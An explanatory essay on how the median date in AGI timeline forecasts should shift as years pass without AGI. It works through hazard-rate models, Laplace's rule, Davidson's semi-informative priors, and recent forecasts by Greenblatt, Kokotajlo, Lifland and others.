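The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and summed them up as this decade or bust. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argued that limits on chips, power and money would end this growth around 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, where he expected the easy gains to run out, so the yearly probability of AGI would drop sharply. *The case for AGI by 2030* similarly argues that neither computing power nor investment in algorithmic research can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

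In July 2026, Wiblin still expected a slowdown if AGI had not come by 2030. The AI industry has been growing partly by taking chip production away from phones, computers and gaming, and by 2030 it is on track to use a huge fraction of all the chips and memory being made. After that, it can grow only about as fast as chip production. The world's stock of chip-printing machines was growing by about 20% a year, while the computing power available to AI was tripling each year.

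*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of such a slowdown. In its model, each doubling of training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, and algorithms improve in step with the compute spent on experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow years. A forecaster who thinks AGI may need capabilities far beyond today's should therefore expect a larger fall in the hazard than one who thinks AGI is close.

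The model treats computing power as the only input to better algorithms, so it leaves out AI speeding up AI research. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips. METR's estimate is evidence that AI labour already matters, so these delays are probably too long. But the model's assumption could still turn out to be right later. Wiblin thinks that if a company replaced all its researchers with AI, the pace of progress might only double, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. It might also increase ten- or twentyfold.

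A commenter who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario replied to Patel on this point. The two roughly agreed that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by about 2028. For AI that learns on the job as well as a person does, Patel gave even odds by 2032, and the commenter gave even odds by the end of 2028. The commenter expected AI that outperforms human programmers to speed up algorithmic progress so much that the remaining advances would follow within the same year. Patel expected them to take years of ordinary research, some of it after growth in computing power had slowed.

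Many forecasters include both acceleration and slowdown. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and the number of human researchers, their model still showed an acceleration but moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

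The hazard falls much more slowly under Patel's lognormal than his argument implies. With a sigma of 1 and a median seven years away, matching his 2032 date, the hazard would peak in late 2029 at about 12% a year, close to when he expected the slowdown. It would still be about 8% twenty years after the forecast. With this sigma, a lognormal forecast never drifts by more than about 1.25 years per year. The drift would be much larger if the hazard collapsed after 2030.

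The yearly probability of AGI arriving can fall while the hazard stays the same. In an exponential forecast, each year gets less of the original probability than the year before simply because AGI may already have arrived. A chart with shorter bars for later years therefore doesn't imply a falling hazard, though Patel's argument about computing power does.

### Where the median lies relative to the peak

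If the hazard is 10% a year now and 4% a year at the median date, the median moves later by 10/4, or 2.5 years, for every quiet year. For example, a forecast made at the start of 2027 might assume a hazard of 10% a year until the end of 2030 and 4% after that. Its median is in spring 2038, and after four quiet years it moves to spring 2048. If the hazard is instead 4% first and then 10%, the median starts in spring 2036, and the same four years move it later by only about a year and a half.

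The hazard falls nearly as much in a forecast published in January 2023. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI by a demanding version of the Turing test and gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The average annual hazard is about 7% between 2026 and 2030, 3% from then until 2050, and just over 1% for the rest of the century. If the only news were that AGI had not arrived, the median would be about 2044 in 2026 and would slip about eleven years, to the mid-2050s, by 2030. The group's published date for 90% probability, 2164, understates the tail because it is an average of only six of the eight forecasters' dates. The other two thought the chance of AGI would never reach 90%, because a catastrophe might come first.

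Most forecasters publish too little about later years to calculate their drift precisely. Redwood Research's two figures, 15% by 2029 and 45% by 2033, determine the hazard only until 2033, and the median falls after that. If the hazard then stays at 11% a year, the median moves from late 2033 to mid-2035 by the start of 2029, a drift of a year and a half in just under three and a half years. The drift over the same period is three years if the slowdown in computing power halves the hazard after 2033, and nine months if automated research doubles it.

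Forecasters who work closely together can also assume very different hazard shapes. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts for the software-engineering milestone, Kokotajlo's average hazard was about the same from his 10th percentile to his median as from his median to his 90th percentile. Halstead's fell from about 29% a year to 8%, and Lifland's from about 23% to 4%. The later averages cover two decades for Halstead and four for Lifland, so the hazard just after each median was probably higher than the average. The falling hazard still helps explain why Lifland's median would slip so much further than Kokotajlo's once the 10th-percentile date had passed.

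Recent evidence supports a hazard that is rising now, and the main disagreement is about what happens after about 2030. That disagreement hardly affects the drift at first for someone whose median is in 2027 or 2028, because the hazard is rising both now and at the median. Their median should slip by less than a year per year. The disagreement matters much more for someone whose median is in the mid-2030s and who expects computing power to become scarce. Their drift may still be modest today, but it will increase as the hazard nears its peak and be fastest around the end of the decade.

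Patel's forecast seems to have moved from one group to the other. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, before the slowdown he had described. If he still thinks the hazard will fall after 2030, his forecast date should move later slowly for the next few years, then very quickly if superintelligence still hasn't arrived.

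## Drift when the arrival rate must be learned

Nobody knows the hazard rate for AGI, so a forecaster has to infer it, and every year without AGI is evidence that the rate is low. As a result, the forecast date can slip much faster than it would under any single rate the forecaster considers possible.

Suppose a forecaster believes the hazard is constant but can't tell whether it is 20% or 2% a year, and thinks the two equally likely. The median date is the end of year 9. Out of 1,000 simulated futures, 500 with each hazard, 184 of those with the 20% hazard and 452 of those with the 2% hazard still have no AGI after five years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance that the hazard is 20% drops from 50% to 29%, and the median date moves to year 23. That is a shift of fourteen years, compared with five if the forecaster had known the hazard, whichever it was.

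A constant but unknown hazard therefore behaves like a falling one. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, stresses that this happens because the observer's knowledge changes, even if the process itself does not. He also shows that learning keeps adding to the drift indefinitely only if the forecaster allows for hazards arbitrarily close to zero. In the two-hazard example, the forecaster is certain that the hazard is at least 2%, so the drift eventually falls toward one year per year. By year 20, hardly any fast futures remain, and the date slips by only about 1.2 years per year.

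The forecast date can slip by more than a year per year even when the hazard is rising. If the hazard rises in proportion to time and the forecaster knows how steeply, the date always slips by less than a year per year. Ord considers a forecaster who doesn't know the steepness and treats every value up to some maximum as equally likely. The survival probability then eventually falls as the inverse square of time, which makes the date slip by about 1.4 years per year. A forecaster who is confident that the hazard is rising, but unsure how steeply, can therefore have a faster drift than one who knows that the hazard is constant.

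### A formula for the drift

Two possible hazards are too few for a serious forecast. The usual choice for an unknown rate is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two settings. The shape, a, measures how well the forecaster knows the rate, with larger values meaning less uncertainty. The other setting, b, is a number of years. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

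survival probability at time t = (b / (b + t))^a.

The hazard at time t is then a / (b + t), which falls as t grows. Setting the survival probability to half its current value gives a median remaining wait of (b + t) × (2^(1/a) − 1). This wait grows by 2^(1/a) − 1 years per year, and the present also moves forward, so

rate of the median date = 2^(1/a), in years per year.

The median date moves two years later per year without news when a is 1, and four when a is one half. As a grows, the drift approaches one year per year, the same as for a known constant hazard. The other setting, b, affects where the median is but not how fast it moves. The mean date exists only if a is greater than 1, and it moves later by a / (a − 1) years per year.

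For an event that has happened before, a is roughly the number of times it has happened. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) estimate the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or above in Chile in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. From the last three such earthquakes, they get a formula with a equal to 2, because the first only marks the start of the observation period. The median date of the next earthquake would move 1.4 years later for each year without one. With the last fourteen, going back to 1906, a is 13 and the median date would move about 1.05 years later.

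Sornette and Knopoff make the same point about a memoryless process, in which the hazard is constant. The time already waited does not change the expected remaining wait if the rate is known beforehand, but it does if the rate must be estimated. They estimate the average interval between earthquakes by adding the current quiet period to the completed intervals and dividing by the number of intervals, including the current one. With four completed intervals, each quiet year adds a fifth of a year to the estimate.

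AGI has never arrived, so its record has no completed intervals. Sornette and Knopoff's formula would put the average wait at the time waited so far, so the expected date would slip by two years per year. But their formula treats the current interval as if it ended today. Without that assumption, the best-fitting hazard is zero. Sevilla and Erdil avoid a zero hazard by adding one imaginary arrival to the record, which makes a equal to 1. The forecast then slips by two years per year, as it does under the oldest rule for this problem.

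### Laplace's rule, counted from 1956

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed beforehand that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The answer, known as Laplace's rule of succession, is (n + 1) / (n + 2). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes it as the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of inference after Bayes's own.

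For AGI, the trials are years of research and the unbroken run is one of failures. After N failed years, the chance of another failure is (N + 1) / (N + 2), which leaves 1 / (N + 2) for AGI next year. The chance of k more failures in a row is

(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + k)/(N + k + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + k + 1).

This equals one half when k is N + 1, so the median wait is one year longer than the time already spent. Each further failure takes a year and also lengthens the remaining wait by a year, which moves the median arrival date two years later. The table counts trials from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually taken as the start of AI research.

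| Year of forecast | Failed years | Chance of AGI in the next year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1 | 1 in 3 | 1959 |
| 1970 | 14 | 1 in 16 | 1985 |
| 2020 | 64 | 1 in 66 | 2085 |
| 2026 | 70 | 1 in 72 | 2097 |

The rule suits only someone who knows almost nothing about the rate. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticises the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott for applying an equivalent formula to nearly everything. If an excited atom is known to last 20 minutes on average and has lasted 15 so far, Gott's formula gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour. The right figure is about 5%, however long the atom has already lasted.

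### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. Under Laplace's rule, they should assign a 20% chance to AGI arriving between 2020 and 2036, which Davidson thought was far too high.

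His main objection is that the rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone using it at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a forecast that starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year probability is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. This choice doesn't affect the drift, because the median wait is always the time already spent plus one trial, so the median date still moves two years later for each year without AGI.

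Davidson chose the first-trial probability from the record of comparable projects. He listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and eventually built, taking a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fields that failed, he took a 25% chance of success within a century as a conservative estimate for AGI, which corresponds to about 1 in 300 for the first year. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1 in 130. He called all these arguments weak and settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

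His second setting is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. It plays the same role as the parameter a in the gamma formula. With a first-trial probability of 1/X and v virtual successes, the chance of AGI next year after n failures is 1 / (X + n/v). The table starts from a first-trial probability of 1 in 100.

| Virtual successes | Chance after 50 failed years | Chance after 100 failed years | Drift of the median, in years per year |
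|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 300 | about 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 150 | about 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 110 | about 1.1 |

Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, because a century of failure should lower an initial estimate of 1 in 100 noticeably but not drastically. The choice hardly affects his probability of AGI by 2036, but within that range the forecast can drift later by anywhere from two to four years for each year without news.

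The first-trial probability has the opposite pattern. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the median date moved from 2255 in 1956 to 2383 in 2020. That is a slip of 128 years in 64 years, the same rate as under Laplace's rule. Over the same period, the chance of AGI in the next year fell only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The median can therefore slip a long way on very weak evidence if the forecast spreads its later probability thinly enough.

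Assuming that every trial has the same chance of success is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson also tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. The yearly chance then starts very low, exceeds the simple model's after 25 to 50 years and later declines slowly. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast date would hardly slip in the early decades, even though the forecaster is still learning about the rate.

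### When one year holds many trials

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1960, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. He set the first-trial probability for researcher-years so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research, would get the same forecast as with calendar years. Judging by published papers, AI was growing at about 11% a year, which gives about ten trials a year instead of four.

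| Definition of a trial | AGI by 2036, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 1–10% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 2–15% |
| 1% more training compute | 13–15% | 2–25% |

The compute figures are highest partly because he gave weight to starting the count much later, which removes most of the failures. He combined the three definitions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%. He thought anything from 1% to 18% was reasonable. Epoch AI puts the median of the combined forecast after 2100.

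These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out everything known about what AI systems could do, and evidence from capability trends has since moved most forecasts much earlier. The framework still helps show how growth in research inputs affects the drift.

More trials per year bring the median closer, but they do not by themselves slow or speed up its movement. Suppose there is one virtual success and the inputs grow at a steady percentage rate, so that every year holds the same number of trials. The date then moves two years per year, whether a year holds four trials or a hundred. What matters is whether the pace changes:

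rate of the median date = 2 × (trials per year now) / (trials per year at the median date).

Judging by Wiblin's figures for AI computing power and chip-printing machines, the change could be large. If training compute tripled every year now but grew by only 20% a year at the median date, the current year would count as about 110 trials and a year at the median date as about 18. The median would then slip by twelve years for every year that passed. If the inputs were growing faster at the median date than they are today, the median would slip by less than two years for every year that passed.

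The drift also depends on whether a trial is a fixed percentage increase in research or a fixed amount of it. Davidson considered counting each researcher-year as one trial. If the total number of researcher-years grows by 11% a year, it doubles about every 6.6 years. After enough failures, the median wait settles at 6.6 years, and the forecast date moves one year later each year. Ord likewise found that learning about the rate stops lengthening the wait once the underlying hazard rises exponentially. Davidson rejected this definition of a trial because even a thousand years of failure, with research still growing, would leave the forecaster just as optimistic about the following year.

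### Counting the same years twice

Rescaling the forecast to exclude the years that have passed already accounts for the evidence that waiting provides about the arrival rate, so moving the date again because AGI now looks harder would count that evidence twice. A forecaster's distribution is an average over all the rates they think possible, and the early years get much of their probability from the fast ones. Removing those years therefore removes a larger share of the probability on fast rates than on slow ones. Caves derives the rescaling rule directly from Bayes's theorem, with no second adjustment.

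Laplace's rule provides a check on the quantile shortcut. In 2020 the rule gave AGI about an 8.5% chance of arriving by 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the shortcut puts the new median at the old 54th percentile, which is 2097. Reapplying the rule with six more years of failure also gives 2097.

The two-hazard example gives an idea of how large the errors can be.

| Calculation after five years without AGI | Median date |
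|---|---|
| One fixed hazard of 7.7%, chosen to match the original median | year 14 |
| Rescaling the overall forecast | year 23 |
| Rescaling, then lowering the odds of the fast hazard a second time | year 32 |

The second row is correct. The first leaves out what the forecaster has learned about the rate, and the third counts it twice.

Davidson shows that leaving it out makes a forecaster inconsistent. Suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or never makes one, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone who keeps the odds at 50-50 after every silent press gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so puts the chance of three silent presses at 42%. But they also think there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so three silent presses must be at least that likely, and the correct figure is 56%.

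A forecaster who combines several models of AI progress must likewise reweight them as years pass without AGI. Davidson gives an example that starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. After 64 years without AGI, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. Keeping them equal would raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.4% to 9.5%.

Published percentiles usually describe a forecaster's overall view, so the quantile shortcut needs no further correction for learning. A model run with fixed parameters may also produce a spread of arrival dates, if it includes chance, but rescaling that spread cannot show that a parameter was too optimistic. The forecaster can fix this by drawing new parameters for each run from the full range they consider plausible, then discarding the runs in which AGI has already arrived. The remaining runs will tend to have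 slower parameters.

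## Deciding what counts as no news

The rescaling formula assumes that the forecaster has learned only one thing since the last forecast, which is that AGI has not arrived. Real forecasters always learn more than that. They see new models, benchmark scores and reports from AI companies about their own engineers, so someone who says there was "no news" this year could mean three quite different things:

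- They have observed only that AGI has not arrived. The date then moves later or stays where it was, as the formulas describe.
- They have watched progress, and it matched what they expected. The date can then move earlier.
- Something they thought might happen on the way to AGI has not happened. The date then usually moves later, often by much more than non-arrival alone would justify.

### When a milestone has to come first

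Suppose AGI always arrives exactly five years after some visible milestone, and the milestone is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. AGI could then arrive at any time between years 5 and 15, with a median of year 10. AGI could not have arrived in the first two years, so the elapsed probability is zero, and seeing no AGI by then leaves the median at year 10.

A forecaster who has also been watching for the milestone knows that it hasn't come either. The milestone has eight equally likely years left, which puts AGI between years 7 and 15 and moves the median to year 11. The forecast therefore drifts by half a year per year, as in the original ten-year example. Someone who can't see the milestone will make the same correction five years later, in year 7, when two of the possible years for AGI itself have passed.

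If the milestone is years away, neither forecaster learns anything from a quiet year. But few people are certain that the milestone will come before AGI, so a realistic forecast leaves some chance that AGI will arrive first. If that chance is 1% for the coming year, a year without AGI moves the median later, from the 50th percentile of the old forecast to the 50.5th. That shift is about five weeks if the forecast puts 5% on each year around the median.

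In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a forecast that uses a milestone of this kind and tracks how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers with AI worked twice as fast as without it, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the software-engineering milestone would come when they worked about 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

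In this simple model, the lack of full coding automation in the autumn of 2026 is not evidence, because every version of the forecast predicted it. A new estimate of the speed-up would be evidence. Engineers would work about 2.5 times as fast after three months on trend. If they still worked only twice as fast by then, the date would slip by at least three months, and by more if Kokotajlo also concluded that the gain was growing more slowly than he had thought.

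### When progress is exactly on trend

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress has one of three speeds. Fast progress would bring AGI in year 4, middling progress in year 6 and slow progress in year 20, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The median arrival date is year 6 and the mean is year 9. AGI can't arrive in the first year, so its non-arrival that year doesn't alone change the forecast.

But one year of progress is a rough guide to the true speed. Suppose the year's progress matches the true speed 80% of the time. If the true speed is fast or slow, the year looks middling the other 20% of the time. If the true speed is middling, the year looks fast 10% of the time and slow 10% of the time.

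| How the year looks | Chance | New probabilities for years 4, 6 and 20 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Middling | 50% | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Slow | 25% | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 20 | 17.2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 9 | 9 |

The forecaster most expected a middling year, but such a year still moves the mean from 9 to 7.2. It shifts 15 percentage points of probability from year 4 to year 6, which adds 0.3 years to the mean, and another 15 from year 20 to year 6, which subtracts 2.1 years.

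So a year on trend is typical, but it still moves the forecast. The mean date has a 75% chance of moving earlier and a 25% chance of moving 8.2 years later, which makes the expected change zero. When simply waiting for an event, by contrast, the date is likely to move later and unlikely to move earlier.

The median stays at year 6 after a middling year, but the chances of meeting particular deadlines change. The chance of AGI by year 5 falls from 25% to 10% because fast progress now looks less likely, and the chance by year 6 rises from 75% to 90% because slow progress also looks less likely. Someone who follows only one of these deadlines could therefore conclude that AGI looks closer or further away, depending on which one they follow.

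The mean moves earlier here because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. If the three dates were 4, 6 and 8, a middling year would leave the mean at 6. If they were 4, 18 and 20, the mean would move later, from 15 to 16.8. Most AGI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so progress on trend should usually bring their mean dates earlier.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt says he moved to shorter timelines partly because AI was improving faster than exponentially on software tasks whose results are easy to check. This had begun somewhat earlier than his median expectation. But he adds in a footnote that his timelines would have shortened even if it had begun exactly when he expected, because they had been long mainly because of the slow tails on many different factors.

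The same post shows that on-trend news can move a median too. Greenblatt's median was early 2031 for the point at which an AI company would be better off losing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything was about three and a half years later, in 2034, but he thought the time between the two milestones would probably be only about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart than that because the later one reflects the chance of a long delay at either step. If the first milestone arrives in early 2031, exactly on its median date, a long delay at the first step is ruled out. The median for the second milestone should then move more than a year earlier, to around late 2032.

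### On trend compared with what?

To know whether progress is on trend, a forecaster needs a record of what they expected. They can write a detailed scenario, later measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and adjust the dates. Kokotajlo does this with *AI 2027*. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, the software-engineering milestone would come in mid-2027, and at 60%, it would come in early 2028.

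But a scenario need not be anyone's median forecast. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding by early 2027, but Lifland's median at the time for a slightly more demanding coding milestone was 2030. Progress at three quarters of the scenario's pace is therefore still much faster than he expected, and could give him good reason to shorten his timelines even though it is behind the scenario's schedule.

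The result also depends on which measurements go into the comparison. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at 58–66% of the scenario's pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, but either choice would have been defensible beforehand.

The choice of measure made an even larger difference later in the year. In August, AI's speedup of software research was well behind most other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the difference may be real acceleration, and some may come from a new way of estimating the speedup, which is hard to measure. A forecaster who called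 August's figures "on trend" would therefore have needed to specify which measures they meant.

Greenblatt's August 2025 post is a more usable record because it includes a measure and a rate. He expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, which would bring AI to two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028. Anyone can compare this forecast with later measurements. The post also separates the progress he expected from the faster progress he had thought possible, which changed his forecast that summer.

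### The jump that did not come in 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year. AI companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and attempting much larger training runs. If both went well, AI might have reached an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by August.

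AI progress in 2025 was faster than usual, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. But there was no very large jump, even after several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. So in Redwood Research's August update, Greenblatt lowered his estimates of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 and by the start of 2033.

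Very little of this was no-news drift. Full automation of AI research in the first months of 2025 was always very unlikely, so 2% is a high estimate of the elapsed probability.

| Chance of full automation by | January 2025 | Drift alone, assuming 2% elapsed | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 23.5% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 49% | 45% |

Drift accounts for about 1.5 of the ten points in the first row and one of the five in the second. Non-arrival could explain all of either change only if Greenblatt had given full automation a 9–12% chance of arriving within about eight months.

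The rest came from the missing jump. Going from 23.5% to 15% implies that the year's evidence was a little under 60% as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't. He would have dropped to zero if he had thought early automation was impossible without a jump in 2025, and stayed at 23.5% if he had thought the jump was equally likely whether or not early automation was coming.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that month. OpenAI might have been trying to match its competitors with the smallest and cheapest model possible while developing better ones. If so, a modest release would be weaker evidence against fast progress, because OpenAI would have released something similar whether or not progress was fast. Greenblatt's argument also drew on the year's other models, but the objection applies to any missing precursor.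 A precursor's absence is informative only to the extent that someone was trying to produce it and would have shown the result.

Much like the missing milestone in the five-year example, the missing jump made some of the drift happen earlier. Suppose 2029 begins without automated AI research and there has been no other news. The January 2025 forecast, rescaled in the usual way, would give a 33% chance of automation by the start of 2033, and the August 2025 forecast would give 35%. The two are close because the August revision had already removed much of the early probability that would otherwise have disappeared over the next three years. Someone who lowers a forecast when a precursor fails to appear should therefore expect less drift afterwards.

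Some possible bad news was also absent that year. Greenblatt took progress at or somewhat above the trend as evidence that AI would keep improving fairly fast for longer, instead of levelling off shortly after GPT-4. He thought one could reasonably argue that this should raise the chance of automation by 2033, just as a middling year raises the chance of meeting the later deadline in the three-speed example. But he did not think it outweighed the absence of a jump.

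The absence of good news can itself be news. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives a simple example, which he credits to Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death starts at 8%. If they pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, it rises to 10%. For AGI, the equivalent of the sign is a plateau. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* recalls giving a 30% chance that the improvements from larger language models would stop. The improvements continued with GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and the commenter's timelines shortened.

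Kokotajlo and colleagues treat even the lack of a retraction as weak evidence that AI will automate AI research early. Some researchers at AI companies had predicted that this would happen very soon, and by April 2026 they were still repeating the prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if nobody at the companies had believed in automation by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people do believe in it must count at least slightly in its favour.

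Greenblatt kept his lower forecast for about half a year. By early 2026, new models had twice exceeded his expectations, and AI agents had completed software projects that would take people months or years. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seemed to be about twenty times as long. Redwood Research's 2026 post puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, almost exactly what it was in January 2025.

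### Whether predictable revisions are a fault

Greenblatt's forecast went down and then up, but critics of AGI forecasters more often object to forecasts that keep moving in the same direction. Yudkowsky, who named conservation of expected evidence, wrote in a Facebook post that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that you jumped to six years earlier. He wondered whether the forecasting platform Metaculus would give saner answers if it asked what its own forecast would be in three years.

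Yudkowsky also criticised Metaculus in 2022, when its forecast for an early form of general AI moved sharply earlier after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could handle both language and games. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky was implying a superior record without having made forecasts that anyone could score. In the comments, Kokotajlo accepted that Yudkowsky barely had a track record but agreed that the forecast should have moved before the announcement, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

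David Johnston, who had been forecasting that question, moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato. The question required one system to combine language and games, and he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to build it. Researchers might have found the combination uninteresting and left it until long after it was possible. Gato removed that doubt. His earlier date was not obviously a mistake, because what AI could do and what researchers would choose to build were separate uncertainties.

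Lewis makes a more general point in his reply to Yudkowsky. A consistent forecaster's revisions can be predictable because of what the forecaster already believes, as well as because a deadline is getting closer. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election should expect that the next piece of evidence will probably favour that candidate. In Lewis's example, good news raises the figure to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%. For the expected change to be zero, good news must be twice as likely as bad news. A run of small increases is then the most likely result, even for a forecaster who makes no mistakes.

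Only this second mechanism can defend a run of ever-earlier AGI dates, since the passing of time makes such a run harder to explain.

Lewis also considers forecasts of quantities, which are the most relevant to dates. If a forecast has a long tail on one side, evidence will usually move its average towards the most likely value, with a small chance of moving it far out along the tail. His example is a start-up's market value, which will probably fall towards zero but could become enormous. The most likely date in an AGI forecast is usually well before the mean, so typical evidence should move the mean earlier, against the no-news drift, as it does in the three-speed example.

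This is a good defence of a falling mean but a much weaker one of a falling median. The lognormal forecast with a median of ten years and a sigma of 1 has a mean of 16.5 years. The true date has a 69% chance of coming before the mean but, by definition, only a 50% chance of coming before the median. If evidence exactly matches what the forecaster expected and halves the variance of the logarithm of the wait, the mean drops to 12.8 years and the median stays at ten.

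Partial evidence can still be more likely than not to move the median earlier, as with Greenblatt's two milestones. In the example with possible dates of 2030, 2032 and 2060, news had a 60% chance of moving the median two years earlier. But as more evidence comes in, the chance that the median ends up earlier than it started has to return to one half. Published AGI forecasts are mostly medians, so Lewis's argument is a better defense of a few moves in the same direction than of a long series.

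Carlsmith adds a limit on the size of predictable moves. A consistent forecaster can never be more than 50% confident that a probability will later double, or more than 10% confident that it will grow tenfold. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance can expect their estimate to rise for a while, but they should put the chance of it ever reaching 20% at no more than 50%.

Someone who replied to Lewis accepted all of this but still treated one-way movement as evidence against a forecaster, because slow updating is a common mistake and produces steady trends more often than correct updating does. They guessed that slow updaters were about twice as likely as correct ones to produce the pattern seen on Metaculus, but admitted that they had made the number up. If it were right, someone who thought there was an even chance that a forecaster was slow would raise that to two in three after seeing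 the pattern.

That seems the right way to settle the disagreement in principle, but the factor can't be two for every series. If time passing would produce the trend by itself, as when a date slips a little later each year, a correct forecaster and a slow one will look much the same, so the factor should be close to one. It should be larger for medians that keep moving earlier, because correct updating would usually make them drift somewhat later.

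*Is Metaculus Slow to Update* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to see whether a rise in the forecast on one day made another rise more likely on the next. Overall, after a one-point rise, the forecast was more likely to fall back, especially on questions with few forecasters, whose numbers are noisy. The questions with the most predictions had perhaps a slight tendency to keep moving the same way, with a correlation of around 0.1 by eye. This test is fair even for lopsided forecasts, because successive changes in a consistent forecast should be uncorrelated on average whatever their shape. But it measured movements over days on mostly resolved questions, while Yudkowsky's complaint was about movements over years on a question that hasn't resolved yet.

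Yudkowsky's remedy for updating too slowly is to jump ahead to where the trend is going, but this may be the wrong correction even if the trend does reflect poor reasoning. A comment on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who keeps hearing that one more person has come to believe some technical claim. Each announcement is a reason to believe it a little more, but if all these people have read the same evidence, the listener can easily count it many times. Their belief will then rise steadily past the level the evidence supports, and they should lower it. AGI forecasters read one another and many of the same METR charts, so a group that shortens its timelines together could be making both mistakes. Some members may be catching up late, as Mowshowitz suspects of the November revisions, while others may be counting each colleague's change of mind as fresh evidence.

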